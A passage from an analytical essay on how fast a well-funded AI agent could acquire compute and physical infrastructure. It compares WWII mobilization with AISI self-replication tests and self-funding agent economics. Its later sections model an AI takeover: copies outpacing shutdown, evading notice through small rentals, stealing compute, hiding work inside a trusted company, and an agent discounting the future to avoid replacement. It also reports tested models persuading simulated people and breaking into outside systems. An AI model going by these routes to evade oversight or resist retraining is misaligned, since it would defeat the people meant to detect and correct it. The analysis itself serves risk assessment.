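Unlike a manager on site, who can see whether a worker has done the job, an agent usually has to rely on evidence that the worker sends. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37 percent of listings asked for photographs, 31 percent for proof of identity and 11 percent for proof of location. Workers can send old or altered photographs, and stricter checks take longer and may put off honest people. The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) treats authenticating workers' evidence without invasive surveillance as an unsolved problem.

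Unreliable work matters more when a plan has many steps. Suppose an agent needs ten errands done at $25 each, and each worker has a 90 percent chance of doing the job properly. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. If the agent sends two workers on every errand and only one has to succeed, the chance of success rises to 99 percent for each errand and 90 percent for the whole plan. The cost rises from $250 to $500, which is still small for an agent with $1 million. But this works only if the workers fail independently and two people can attempt the same errand, which they can't if the errand is delivering a single parcel.

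### Trust, liability and refusal

Workers also need to know that the employer will pay. RentAHuman holds the payment until the work is complete, but this did not protect applicants who did a task before being formally hired. Workers couldn't reliably tell who was hiring them either. The site labeled the poster as "human" on 300 of the 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar examined, including every listing that came through a software channel.

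A worker may accept these risks for a $25 errand. A contractor who spends $200,000 on materials will want a deposit and a customer they can sue. Employees at a warehouse or construction site also need someone to take responsibility for their safety. Andon Labs solves this for Luna by employing the staff itself. When no company backs the agent, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* treats liability for unlawful or dangerous instructions as an open question. Mehta and Deshkumar also warn that some workers may unknowingly become accessories to fraud.

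Unlike machines, workers can refuse or report an odd request. In Project Vend's second phase, the agents were ready to agree on a price for onions to be delivered months later. They dropped the plan after a staff member told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts.

Strangers who need the money may be less careful. On RentAHuman, 79 people applied to a listing for help with the one-time codes that protect online accounts, and 72 applied to another linked to a scheme to impersonate someone in job interviews. Some applicants might have refused once they understood the job, so these numbers probably overstate how many would have done it. Platforms can also screen for such requests. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple rules that flagged 52 of the 303 listings, only one of them wrongly, but someone could have evaded the rules by wording a request more carefully.

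People are least likely to refuse when an agent divides a harmful plan into harmless-looking steps and gives each to a different person. A courier may not know what is in a sealed box. Skilled workers usually need to know more about a job to do it, and they have more to lose. An electrician asked to connect a generator at a site without permits would probably notice they were missing, and could lose a license by going ahead.

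## What wartime mobilization shows

A government at war can draft workers, tell factories what to make and ration whatever runs short. The United States did all of this in the Second World War. Its record shows how quickly a rich country can add physical capacity when it postpones most other uses of its resources.

### American output from 1939 to 1944

The aircraft figures in the table are factory deliveries of military planes, from *Aircraft and Equipment*. The munitions figures are in 1943 prices and come from the War Production Board, which ran industrial mobilization from January 1942.

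| Year | Aircraft | Munitions | Liberty ship building time | Synthetic rubber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Under 6,000, including civilian | No comparable figure | None built | Very little |
| 1940 | 6,028 | $2.8 billion | None built | Very little |
| 1941 | 19,445 | $8.5 billion | 244 days for the first | About 8,000 tons |
| 1942 | 47,675 | $31.6 billion | 118 days in June | About 22,000 tons |
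| 1943 | 85,433 | $56.4 billion | About 30 days late in the year | About 230,000 tons |
| 1944 | 95,272 | $61.3 billion | 42 days on average | About 760,000 tons |

Aircraft output grew almost 16-fold in four years, doubling about once a year. The count understates the growth because the planes got bigger. Nearly half of those delivered in 1941 were trainers, compared with 8 percent in 1944, while deliveries of heavy bombers rose from 318 to 15,173. Factories still missed President Roosevelt's targets, producing 79 percent of the 60,000 planes he wanted for 1942 and 68 percent of the 125,000 he wanted for 1943.

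Liberty ships were simple cargo ships that many yards built to one design. The 244 days for the first ship come from a hobby site, Histclo's *World War II -- Liberty Ships*, but the National Iron & Steel Heritage Museum's *Liberty Ships* also gives more than 200. Naval Gazing (2021), a naval history blog, reports that the average building time fell from 151 days to 118 between May and June 1942. The 30-day figure comes from a University of Houston course page and the 42-day average from the museum. These two figures probably cover different yards, so the gap between them doesn't show that building slowed in 1944.

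These times run from laying the keel to delivering the ship. They exclude the months spent building the yard and the work that factories in 32 states did on parts before the keel was laid. One yard assembled a ship in under five days as a publicity exercise, which required a great deal of earlier work.

Synthetic rubber took longer. Japan's conquests cut off more than 90 percent of US rubber imports, and few factories could make a substitute. *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history, records that in 1942 planners expected about 516,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1943, but factories made less than half of that. This output was just about enough for military and essential needs, partly because the government rationed gasoline nationwide to reduce tire wear. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* argues that the shortage still harmed productivity and the armed forces.

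### Idle workers and converted factories

In 1940 about 15 percent of American workers were unemployed, and many factories were running below capacity. Arms makers could therefore hire millions of people without taking them from other employers. Employment in the aircraft industry rose from under 100,000 in January 1940 to about 2.1 million in late 1943, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944). Workers also became more productive as factories moved to long runs of the same model. The weight of finished airframes per employee rose from 21 pounds in January 1941 to 96 pounds in May 1944.

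The government stopped civilian car production in February 1942, which freed the country's largest group of engineering plants for war work. Carmakers had buildings, managers and suppliers, but much of their equipment could make only car parts. To produce tanks or aircraft engines, they needed new machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal. Machine tools were the early bottleneck because every arms factory needed them, as did any company making more machine tools. *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025) notes that they were almost the only thing the government rationed before Pearl Harbor. Toolmakers raised their annual output from about $200 million in 1939 to $1.3 billion in 1942.

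Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, took three years from groundbreaking to reach its planned output, even with government money and the country's most experienced mass producer in charge. Ford broke ground in April 1941 and planned to make one four-engine B-24 bomber an hour. The plant delivered only a few dozen planes in 1942, as managers struggled with design changes, unsuitable tooling and a shortage of housing for workers. It reached one an hour in the spring of 1944.

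The rapid growth of 1942 also depended on earlier preparation. Britain and France had ordered American aircraft and helped pay for plants, and the US had begun to rearm in 1940. Yet by December 1941 the US had spent barely 5 percent of what it would spend on defense by the end of the war. The first year and a half of rearmament had gone largely into preparing to produce.

By the autumn of 1942 the economy had little spare capacity, and orders increasingly interfered with one another. Buyers had money, but together they had ordered more than the economy could make. In January the armed services had asked for $60 billion of war production that year, while the War Production Board thought $40 billion was feasible. Industry beat the board's estimate by about 10 percent. *Full Tide of War* describes scores of production lines, perhaps hundreds, stopping for short periods because materials had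 run out. Some shipyards held steel they couldn't use for 18 months while builders of urgently needed escort ships didn't have enough. The Army eventually cut its 1942 program from $62 billion to $31 billion.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

Governments at war often hold prices down, so a contractor short of steel can't simply outbid the others. The US first dealt with this by giving each military order a priority rating. Officials gave so many orders the top rating, A-1, that it soon no longer guaranteed priority. In November 1941 they divided A-1 into ten grades and later added still higher ratings.

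The Controlled Materials Plan replaced this queue with rations. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, describe how it worked:

1. Each agency that bought for the war or for civilians estimated how much steel, copper and aluminum it needed.
2. The War Production Board compared the requests with expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
3. The agency cut its program to fit and divided the allotment among its main contractors. Each share came with a number that worked as a ration ticket.
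4. Contractors passed these numbers to their suppliers with their orders, until they reached the mills that made the metal.
5. Anyone who cheated could face a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both.

The plan started partial operation in April 1943 and became compulsory in July. By August it covered fourteen agencies, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). In the last quarter of the year, the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel. The board expected a supply of 15.4 million tons but allotted 16.7 million, or 85 percent of the request.

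Many historians credit the plan with solving the production crisis. Landon-Lane and Rockoff disagree, largely because of the plan's timing. Monthly munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminum production in October, and both then fell because customers ordered less. Agencies and contractors also left some of their allotted metal unused, which suggests that metal was no longer very scarce.

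They compare the mobilization to a gold rush instead. The government offered high prices and paid for factories, and companies and workers hurried to take the money. After-tax corporate profits rose about 40 percent between 1939 and 1942. Critics had faulted the aluminum company Alcoa for expanding too slowly, but it tripled production between 1941 and 1943 once federal contracts offered it good profits at little risk.

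The monthly figures are strong evidence that the plan came too late to explain the boom. They are weaker evidence that money alone would have been enough, because the government had already stopped car production, controlled many prices and put military orders first. Money did much to get the factories built, but once they all had contracts and budgets, someone still had to decide which ones got steel each month.

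### Replacing copper with silver

A buyer can sometimes replace a scarce material with another. The Manhattan Project needed huge electromagnets at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to separate the kind of uranium that could power a bomb. Engineers normally wind such magnets with copper. Early plans called for 5,000 tons of it, according to The E-Sylum, a newsletter for coin collectors. But arms makers also needed copper, and strikes had reduced the supply.

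Silver conducts electricity slightly better than copper. Time's *Silver in Overalls* reported that about 42,000 tons lay unused in government vaults after years of buying to support the silver price. In August 1942 an Army officer asked the Treasury to lend some of it. Inside Science's *Silver Crucial For WWII Bomb* (2010) reports that the Army took almost 15,000 tons over two years. A New Jersey factory formed the silver into coils, which trains carried under guard to Wisconsin. Workers there made the coils into magnets, which were then sent to Tennessee.

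*Our Hidden Past*, from the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, values the silver at $600 million. About 13,000 tons of copper would have done the same job for roughly $3 million at the wartime price of 12 cents a pound. The Army therefore used silver worth nearly 200 times as much as the copper it couldn't get. This was cheap because the Army borrowed the silver and returned nearly all of it. The plant kept the last 67 tons until 1970, and by then only about 0.04 percent of the total was missing.

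A private company with $600 million would have had a much harder time obtaining the silver. The loan equaled roughly six years of American silver mining, so buying that much on the market would have driven up the price. Without the Treasury's stockpile, replacing scarce copper with silver would have created a silver shortage.

Silver did not reduce the plant's need for electricity either. Inside Science cites an estimate that separating the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb took energy equal to 1,400 kilotons of TNT. That is about 1.6 million megawatt-hours, or a steady load of 186 MW for a year. Oak Ridge had that much power available because the Tennessee Valley Authority had been building dams nearby.

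### Did mobilization make factories less productive?

Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, challenges the belief that the war made American manufacturing more efficient. He measures total factor productivity, or output compared with the labor and capital used to make it:

productivity growth = output growth − (0.7 × labor growth) − (0.3 × capital growth)

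By this measure, manufacturing productivity grew about 3 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, then fell 1.4 percent a year from 1941 to 1948. Between 1941 and 1945 it fell 5.1 percent a year. After four years at that rate, a factory would need about 23 percent more labor and capital to produce the same output. This is one estimate of how much efficiency the country lost by changing so quickly what it made.

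Field's main explanation is that companies had to make unfamiliar products at short notice. Shortages also interrupted production and encouraged companies to hoard materials. Companies did learn on the job, but much of what they learned applied to only one product. If a factory gets steadily better at making B-24s and then switches to the larger B-29, its costs jump before they start falling again. Data on either bomber alone would show rising productivity, even if the factory is no more productive at the end than at the beginning.

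Some of the gains in shipbuilding also look less impressive on closer inspection. According to the University of Houston page, output per worker on Liberty ships rose 40 percent a year for three years. Thompson, in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that gains at one of the largest yards went along with more equipment per worker and lower quality, with more ships developing fractures serious enough to endanger their crews.

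The economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced by Field and holds the opposite view, that mobilization laid the foundations for postwar growth. Their disagreement depends partly on how much munitions prices rose. A B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24. If it was also worth three times as much to the Air Force, there was no inflation in bomber prices and output grew faster than Field's method suggests. Bombers had no ordinary market that could show what they were worth, and government statisticians at the time assumed that munitions prices were flat.

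Another economist, Peter Meyer, pointed out that wartime factories hired many inexperienced workers, which could lower measured productivity even if management and equipment improved. Field replied that women were especially good at some of the new work, such as assembling electronics, and that experienced men lost some of their advantage when the products changed. Vincent Geloso offered Canadian data that support Field.

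Comparing 1941 with 1948 is more reliable than using the wartime figures, because both were largely peacetime years with civilian products and prices. The 20-fold rise in munitions output between 1940 and 1943 is compatible with even a large fall in productivity, because the country used far more workers and equipment and accepted that it would use some of them inefficiently.

### Vaccines, shells and drones

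In May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to provide 300 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. The program spent more than $10 billion in its first months. Vaccines had usually taken many years to develop, but regulators authorized two for COVID-19 in December 2020, and companies had released about 64 million doses by the end of January.

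The program saved time by paying companies to build production lines and make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Money could also shorten the trials by paying for more participants. Researchers had to wait until enough of them caught the disease, and doubling the number of participants cuts that wait roughly in half. Money couldn't shorten the three or four weeks between doses or the two months of safety monitoring that regulators wanted. The program also built on years of earlier research on similar viruses and on the mRNA method behind both vaccines.

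Artillery shell production has grown much more slowly. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the US made about 14,000 155 mm shells a month. The Army set a target of 100,000 a month by October 2025, but in mid-2025 it was making about 40,000 and had moved the target date to mid-2026. Output had nearly tripled in a little over three years, with billions of dollars in funding.

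A shell needs a forged steel body, explosive, propellant and a fuze, so a new factory for one part doesn't raise shell output until the supply of the other parts catches up. The US stopped making TNT in the 1980s. In November 2024 the Army signed a $435 million contract for a new TNT plant in Kentucky, due to open in 2028. The US had money and a clear military need, but it was at peace, unemployment was low, and the government didn't order other industries to stop work and make shells.

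Ukraine expanded drone production far more quickly. According to Ukrainian officials, output of small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a camera, rose from about 20,000 a month in early 2024 to 200,000 a month a year later. These drones cost around $500 each, and small workshops can assemble them from motors, batteries and circuit boards that Chinese factories already make in huge numbers for civilian customers. The increase therefore relied on an existing foreign industry, and China has since tightened export rules for some parts.

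Buyers of AI hardware can sometimes benefit from existing capacity in the same way, as xAI did by using an old factory in Memphis. But no idle civilian industry can start making high-bandwidth memory or large gas turbines within months, so for those products the shell program is a better guide than drone production.

### Powers that a private buyer lacks

Anyone with enough money can use some of the methods that made wartime mobilization fast. Alcoa's expansion suggests that a large AI company could also get a supplier to build a factory by paying for it or by promising to buy its output for years.

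Other methods depended on government powers. Under an order of February 1943, the War Production Board could choose which factory would make a scarce valve or motor, and the manufacturer had to accept the order at its regular price. The board could also move orders from an overloaded plant to one with spare capacity. A private buyer can offer a valve maker ten times the usual price, but can't force it to break a promise to another customer.

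Mobilization also required public tolerance, and Americans accepted the draft and rationing of gasoline, shoes and meat because they wanted to win the war. Military spending reached about 40 percent of the economy. The four largest cloud companies' planned investment for 2026 equals only about 2 percent of the economy, but most Americans already oppose having a data center near their homes.

Even with these powers, the US needed about two years to make synthetic rubber in large quantities and three to bring Willow Run to full production. A private company that needs a completely new kind of factory would probably be no faster, unless better technology makes building easier. An AI agent with the same money would face the same limits, and sellers would also doubt its legal standing.

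The Defense Production Act of 1950 still allows the US president to make companies fill national defense orders before others, and the government used it in 2020 to get supplies for vaccine makers. If the government gave data centers the same priority, their owners could get transformers and turbines ahead of other buyers, who would wait longer until manufacturers expanded.

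## Whether the frictions would stop or only slow a superhuman agent

The officials who ran America's war economy needed years to build new industries. A more capable planner might have lost less time to hoarded steel and unsuitable tooling, but how much less depends on the planner. Researchers can test what today's AI agents do with money and accounts, but they can't test an agent far more capable than any person. Estimates for such an agent therefore have to start from the parts of a project that intelligence could shorten.

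### What tests of today's agents have found

The most direct measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *RepliBench* has 20 evaluations of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. The system would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and money or compute, then install copies and keep them running. AISI tested models in a closed environment, with simulated payment companies and cloud providers where possible.

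In an early round of tests in 2025, seven models were good at choosing and paying for cloud servers. Some persuaded simulated people to give them money. All seven models failed an identity check, so AISI thought they would struggle to use ordinary banks without human help, though it expected later models to do better.

The best model scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 evaluations when AISI counted any success in ten attempts. This standard is generous because a model that succeeds only 7 percent of the time has a 52 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.93¹⁰), and a real cloud company might close the account after the second failure.

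AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks results on 11 of the evaluations. In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent. Models did best at obtaining compute and money, and worse at installing copies and keeping them running.

AISI warns that the tasks are simplified and that these models would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent has to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. An agent with an independent 60 percent chance of success at each of four steps would complete all four about 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴). But the newest models in these results date from 2025 and scores were still rising, so agents can probably do more now.

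METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, considered the whole chain in a 2024 analysis of how rogue agents might multiply. It found no decisive barrier to their reaching a large scale. The analysis was about future agents, and nobody has yet shown one reaching that scale.

### Whether an agent can pay its own way

An agent that starts with money can spend it once. To keep going, it has to earn at least as much as it costs to run. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write this condition as

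E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(fees) + C(retries)

where E[R] is expected revenue over some period, and the costs include the work an agent wastes on failed attempts.

A developer reported that an agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. One efficient model reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent with that revenue and that cost would make $32 a week, though the revenue figure is the developer's own claim about a single week. If the agent had to rent its own server with eight H100s at Nebius's on-demand rate of $4.50 per GPU-hour, it would pay about $6,000 a week and soon run out of money.

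Qu and colleagues cite more systematic evidence from a 2025 test, in which agents completed only 2.5 percent of realistic freelance projects to a professional standard. Models have improved since then, but Luna, the agent running a shop for Andon Labs in 2026, lost $62,000 in four months.

Qu and colleagues think economic difficulty will delay self-funding agents but not rule them out, because an agent needs to be profitable in only one narrow kind of work, or only some of the time. That seems right while running costs are falling. But if one agent can do the work profitably, others can too, and competition will push prices down.

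An agent with revenue still needs somewhere to keep it. No jurisdiction licenses AI agents as financial institutions, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents. An agent can avoid some of the banks' identity checks by using digital currencies, which a few cloud and AI services accept.

### What three budgets buy

An agent might instead act through an established company, with that company's credit and legal standing. The table shows roughly what such an agent could have in use over three periods. The estimates are based on H100 rents of $4.50 an hour on demand and $2.35 an hour on contract. The largest budget is close to the $9.7 billion that Microsoft agreed to pay IREN.

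| Budget | In a week | In a year | In five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 13 H100s for the week, or 400 hours of errands | One H100 for three to six months | The same GPU-hours, with better methods for using them |
| $10 million | About 1,000 GPUs in an ordinary month, perhaps none in early 2026 | About 490 H100s all year, or 150 full-time workers | About 100 H100s throughout |
| $10 billion | Little more than $10 million buys, plus some signed contracts | 24,000 new GPUs after about nine months, or eight months of a cluster like Colossus 1 if an owner has one to rent | About 96,000 new GPUs drawing 200 MW, if a site with power is available |

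An agent with $10 billion has 1,000 times as much money as one with $10 million, but how many more GPUs it can get depends on how long it can wait. It can get almost no more in the first week, about 50 times as many in the first year, and nearly 1,000 times as many over five years.

Without the company behind it, the agent would mostly be limited to on-demand rentals and errands. It would also have trouble getting a bank to hold $10 billion if it couldn't explain where the money came from.

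### Thinking, making, moving and waiting for permission

A far more capable agent might shorten these times. The effect is easiest to estimate by dividing a project into work of different kinds. Take an invented data center that needs 60 months:

- 18 months of thinking, such as design, planning and negotiation;
- 24 months of making transformers, buildings and other equipment;
- 3 months of moving equipment to the site;
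- 15 months of waiting for permission.

If these happen one after another and only the thinking gets faster, the new total is

T = T₀[(1 − c) + c/s]

Here T₀ is the original time, *c* is the share of it spent thinking, and *s* is how many times faster the thinking becomes. The formula is the same as Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use for programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. If T₀ is 60 months and *c* is 0.3, doubling the speed of thinking cuts the project to 51 months, and a tenfold speed-up cuts it to about 44. Even at unlimited speed, the project takes 60 × 0.7 = 42 months.

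The answer depends on what counts as thinking. If AI could do half of the 15 months of grid studies and permit reviews, and the agencies let it, *c* would rise to 0.425 and the minimum would fall to 34.5 months. But the steps of a real project overlap. If thinking held up everything else for only 6 of the 60 months, unlimited speed would save only 6 months.

An agent could also speed up the making. Forethought notes that people have built very ambitious factories in less than a year when they really tried. If the agent halved the 24 months of making and eliminated the thinking, the project would take 30 months, half of them spent waiting for permission.

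Over a longer period, making could speed up much more. Forethought's reading of cost data from other industries is that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. Suppose the first doublings take a year each and the growth rate doubles after every three. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take 1.5 years, the next three take nine months, and so on:

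3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years

In theory, the number of robots would become infinite after six years. This would take two years if growth sped up after every doubling, and ten if it sped up after every five. Real growth would slow down long before that, as materials ran short and robots approached the physical limits on how fast they can multiply. The calculation also starts from the point when fully automated robot factories already exist. But for an agent that controls such factories, the slow and fast cases might differ by only eight years.

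### Choosing a different project

The formula applies to a fixed plan, but a better planner might avoid the 60-month project. If it found a site where a solar microgrid could provide power and the whole job took 24 months, it would save 36 months without thinking any faster. That is twice what unlimited speed saves on the original plan. It could also rent an underused cluster, buy a company that already has a grid connection, or replace a scarce material as the Manhattan Project did.

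A superhuman agent may gain most by reducing the compute it needs. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a job that takes 100,000 GPUs today will take about 2,600 GPUs 42 months from now. An agent that tripled the pace of algorithmic research would reach that point in 14 months, probably before anyone could build a 100,000-GPU cluster. But testing new methods takes compute, so an agent short of compute would struggle to discover them.

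Bostrom argues that people can predict what a superintelligence would want to acquire but not how it would do so, because it could devise counterintuitive plans and might even use undiscovered physical phenomena. Nobody can rule this out, so a list of today's routes gives no firm minimum for the time such an agent would need. It is equally hard to base an estimate on the possibility of unknown routes.

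Bostrom points out that an agent might miss out on deals if potential partners couldn't trust it. He suggests it could change its own final goals so that it valued keeping its commitments, then let others verify the change. This could reassure lenders in a way no human borrower can. But lenders have no reliable way to inspect a model's goals today, so for now they would still want collateral.

Delays cost human developers billions of dollars, so they have looked hard for shortcuts and already found many of the obvious ones. Each shortcut can be used only a limited number of times. An old factory, for example, can be converted only once. A superhuman planner would probably find more shortcuts, but the savings from one site don't automatically carry over to a hundred sites.

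### Why delay can be enough

A delay matters more when other people can use the time to interfere. A buyer of 100,000 GPUs has to deal with a utility, a permitting office, lenders and equipment makers, and satellites can photograph the site. Forethought expects many routes to an AI takeover to depend on new physical infrastructure under AI control, so slower construction would give people more time to notice and respond.

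Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each month that somebody recognizes a hostile project and stops it. The chance that the project survives for *m* months is 0.98ᵐ:

| Months to finish | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 60 | 30 percent |
| 42 | 43 percent |
| 12 | 78 percent |
| 1 | 98 percent |

The 2 percent risk is invented, and the true risk would probably rise as the project grew. But the table shows how a friction that only slows construction can still prevent it. Unlimited thinking speed raises the agent's chance of success from 30 to 43 percent, so it is still more likely to fail.

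Governments have sometimes acted within such periods. Texas stopped approving grid connections while ERCOT audited its queue, and the November 2026 export rule gave foreign data centers 90 days to get a license or cut off their larger Chinese customers. They can also be slow. The US took a year to restrict the chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fit the 2022 limits, and xAI ran gas turbines in Memphis for about a year before it had a permit.

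Speed also decides the outcome when an agent spreads copies over many small rentals. In Qu and colleagues' simple model, the copies persist if they start new ones faster than others can shut them down. Suppose the copies increase their number by 20 percent each week and cloud companies remove 10 percent. The population then grows by 10 percent a week and doubles in about seven weeks. If the companies remove 30 percent instead, it halves in about the same time. The companies don't need to find every copy, as long as they keep removing copies faster than the remaining ones can pay for replacements.

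Small purchases are much harder to notice than a construction site. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated spending on computing. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists what a business could check before dealing with an agent, including who operates it, which legal person is responsible for it and how much money it may transfer. These checks would catch careless agents more easily than agents with a cooperative human partner. Qu and colleagues expect central control to make self-funding agents rarer but not to eliminate them.

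Even a large project attracts attention only if it looks unusual. Cloud companies openly build gigawatt campuses, and a utility that checks the applicant's credit learns little about who decided to build. Smugglers also got hundreds of thousands of restricted chips into China through many small orders.

### When delay offers little protection

Construction delays don't affect an agent that can reach its goals on rented computers. For $10 million, it could rent 490 H100s for a year, enough to run about 60 copies of a model continuously if each copy fits on an eight-GPU server. That is very few for taking over an industry, but it might be plenty for breaking into computer systems or running a fraud.

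An agent may also be willing to wait. Bostrom argues that even an agent that discounts future resources could keep expanding forever, because discounting reduces the present cost of each later expedition by the same factor as the present value of what it brings back. This works when costs and gains arrive close together, but a data center costs money years before it produces anything. At a 7 percent annual discount rate, capacity that arrives in five years is worth 71 percent as much as capacity today, but at 50 percent it is worth only 13 percent. An agent that expects its developers to retrain or replace it within a year would have a discount rate at least that high. If it could keep copies somewhere safe, it could be much more patient.

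An agent that steals computing power doesn't need credit or a way to pay. Agents in tests have already gained access to outside organizations' systems without permission, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). But breaking in is easier than running large models on those systems for months without the owners noticing.

People may give an agent what it needs. Qu and colleagues mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot that manages a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and expect other developers to release agents for profit or as experiments. A developer who takes a share of an agent's income has a reason to help it survive. AISI examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI models to financial services and found that those published between December 2024 and July 2025 increasingly allowed models to carry out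 transactions as well as read data.

AI companies are building data centers specifically to run AI systems, and their staff have already dealt with the turbine makers, grid operators and zoning boards. An agent that a company trusts with part of this capacity faces none of the delays of a new project, and its use of the machines looks like ordinary business from outside. Only the company's own monitoring would show whether the agent was using the computers for the company's work or for its own.
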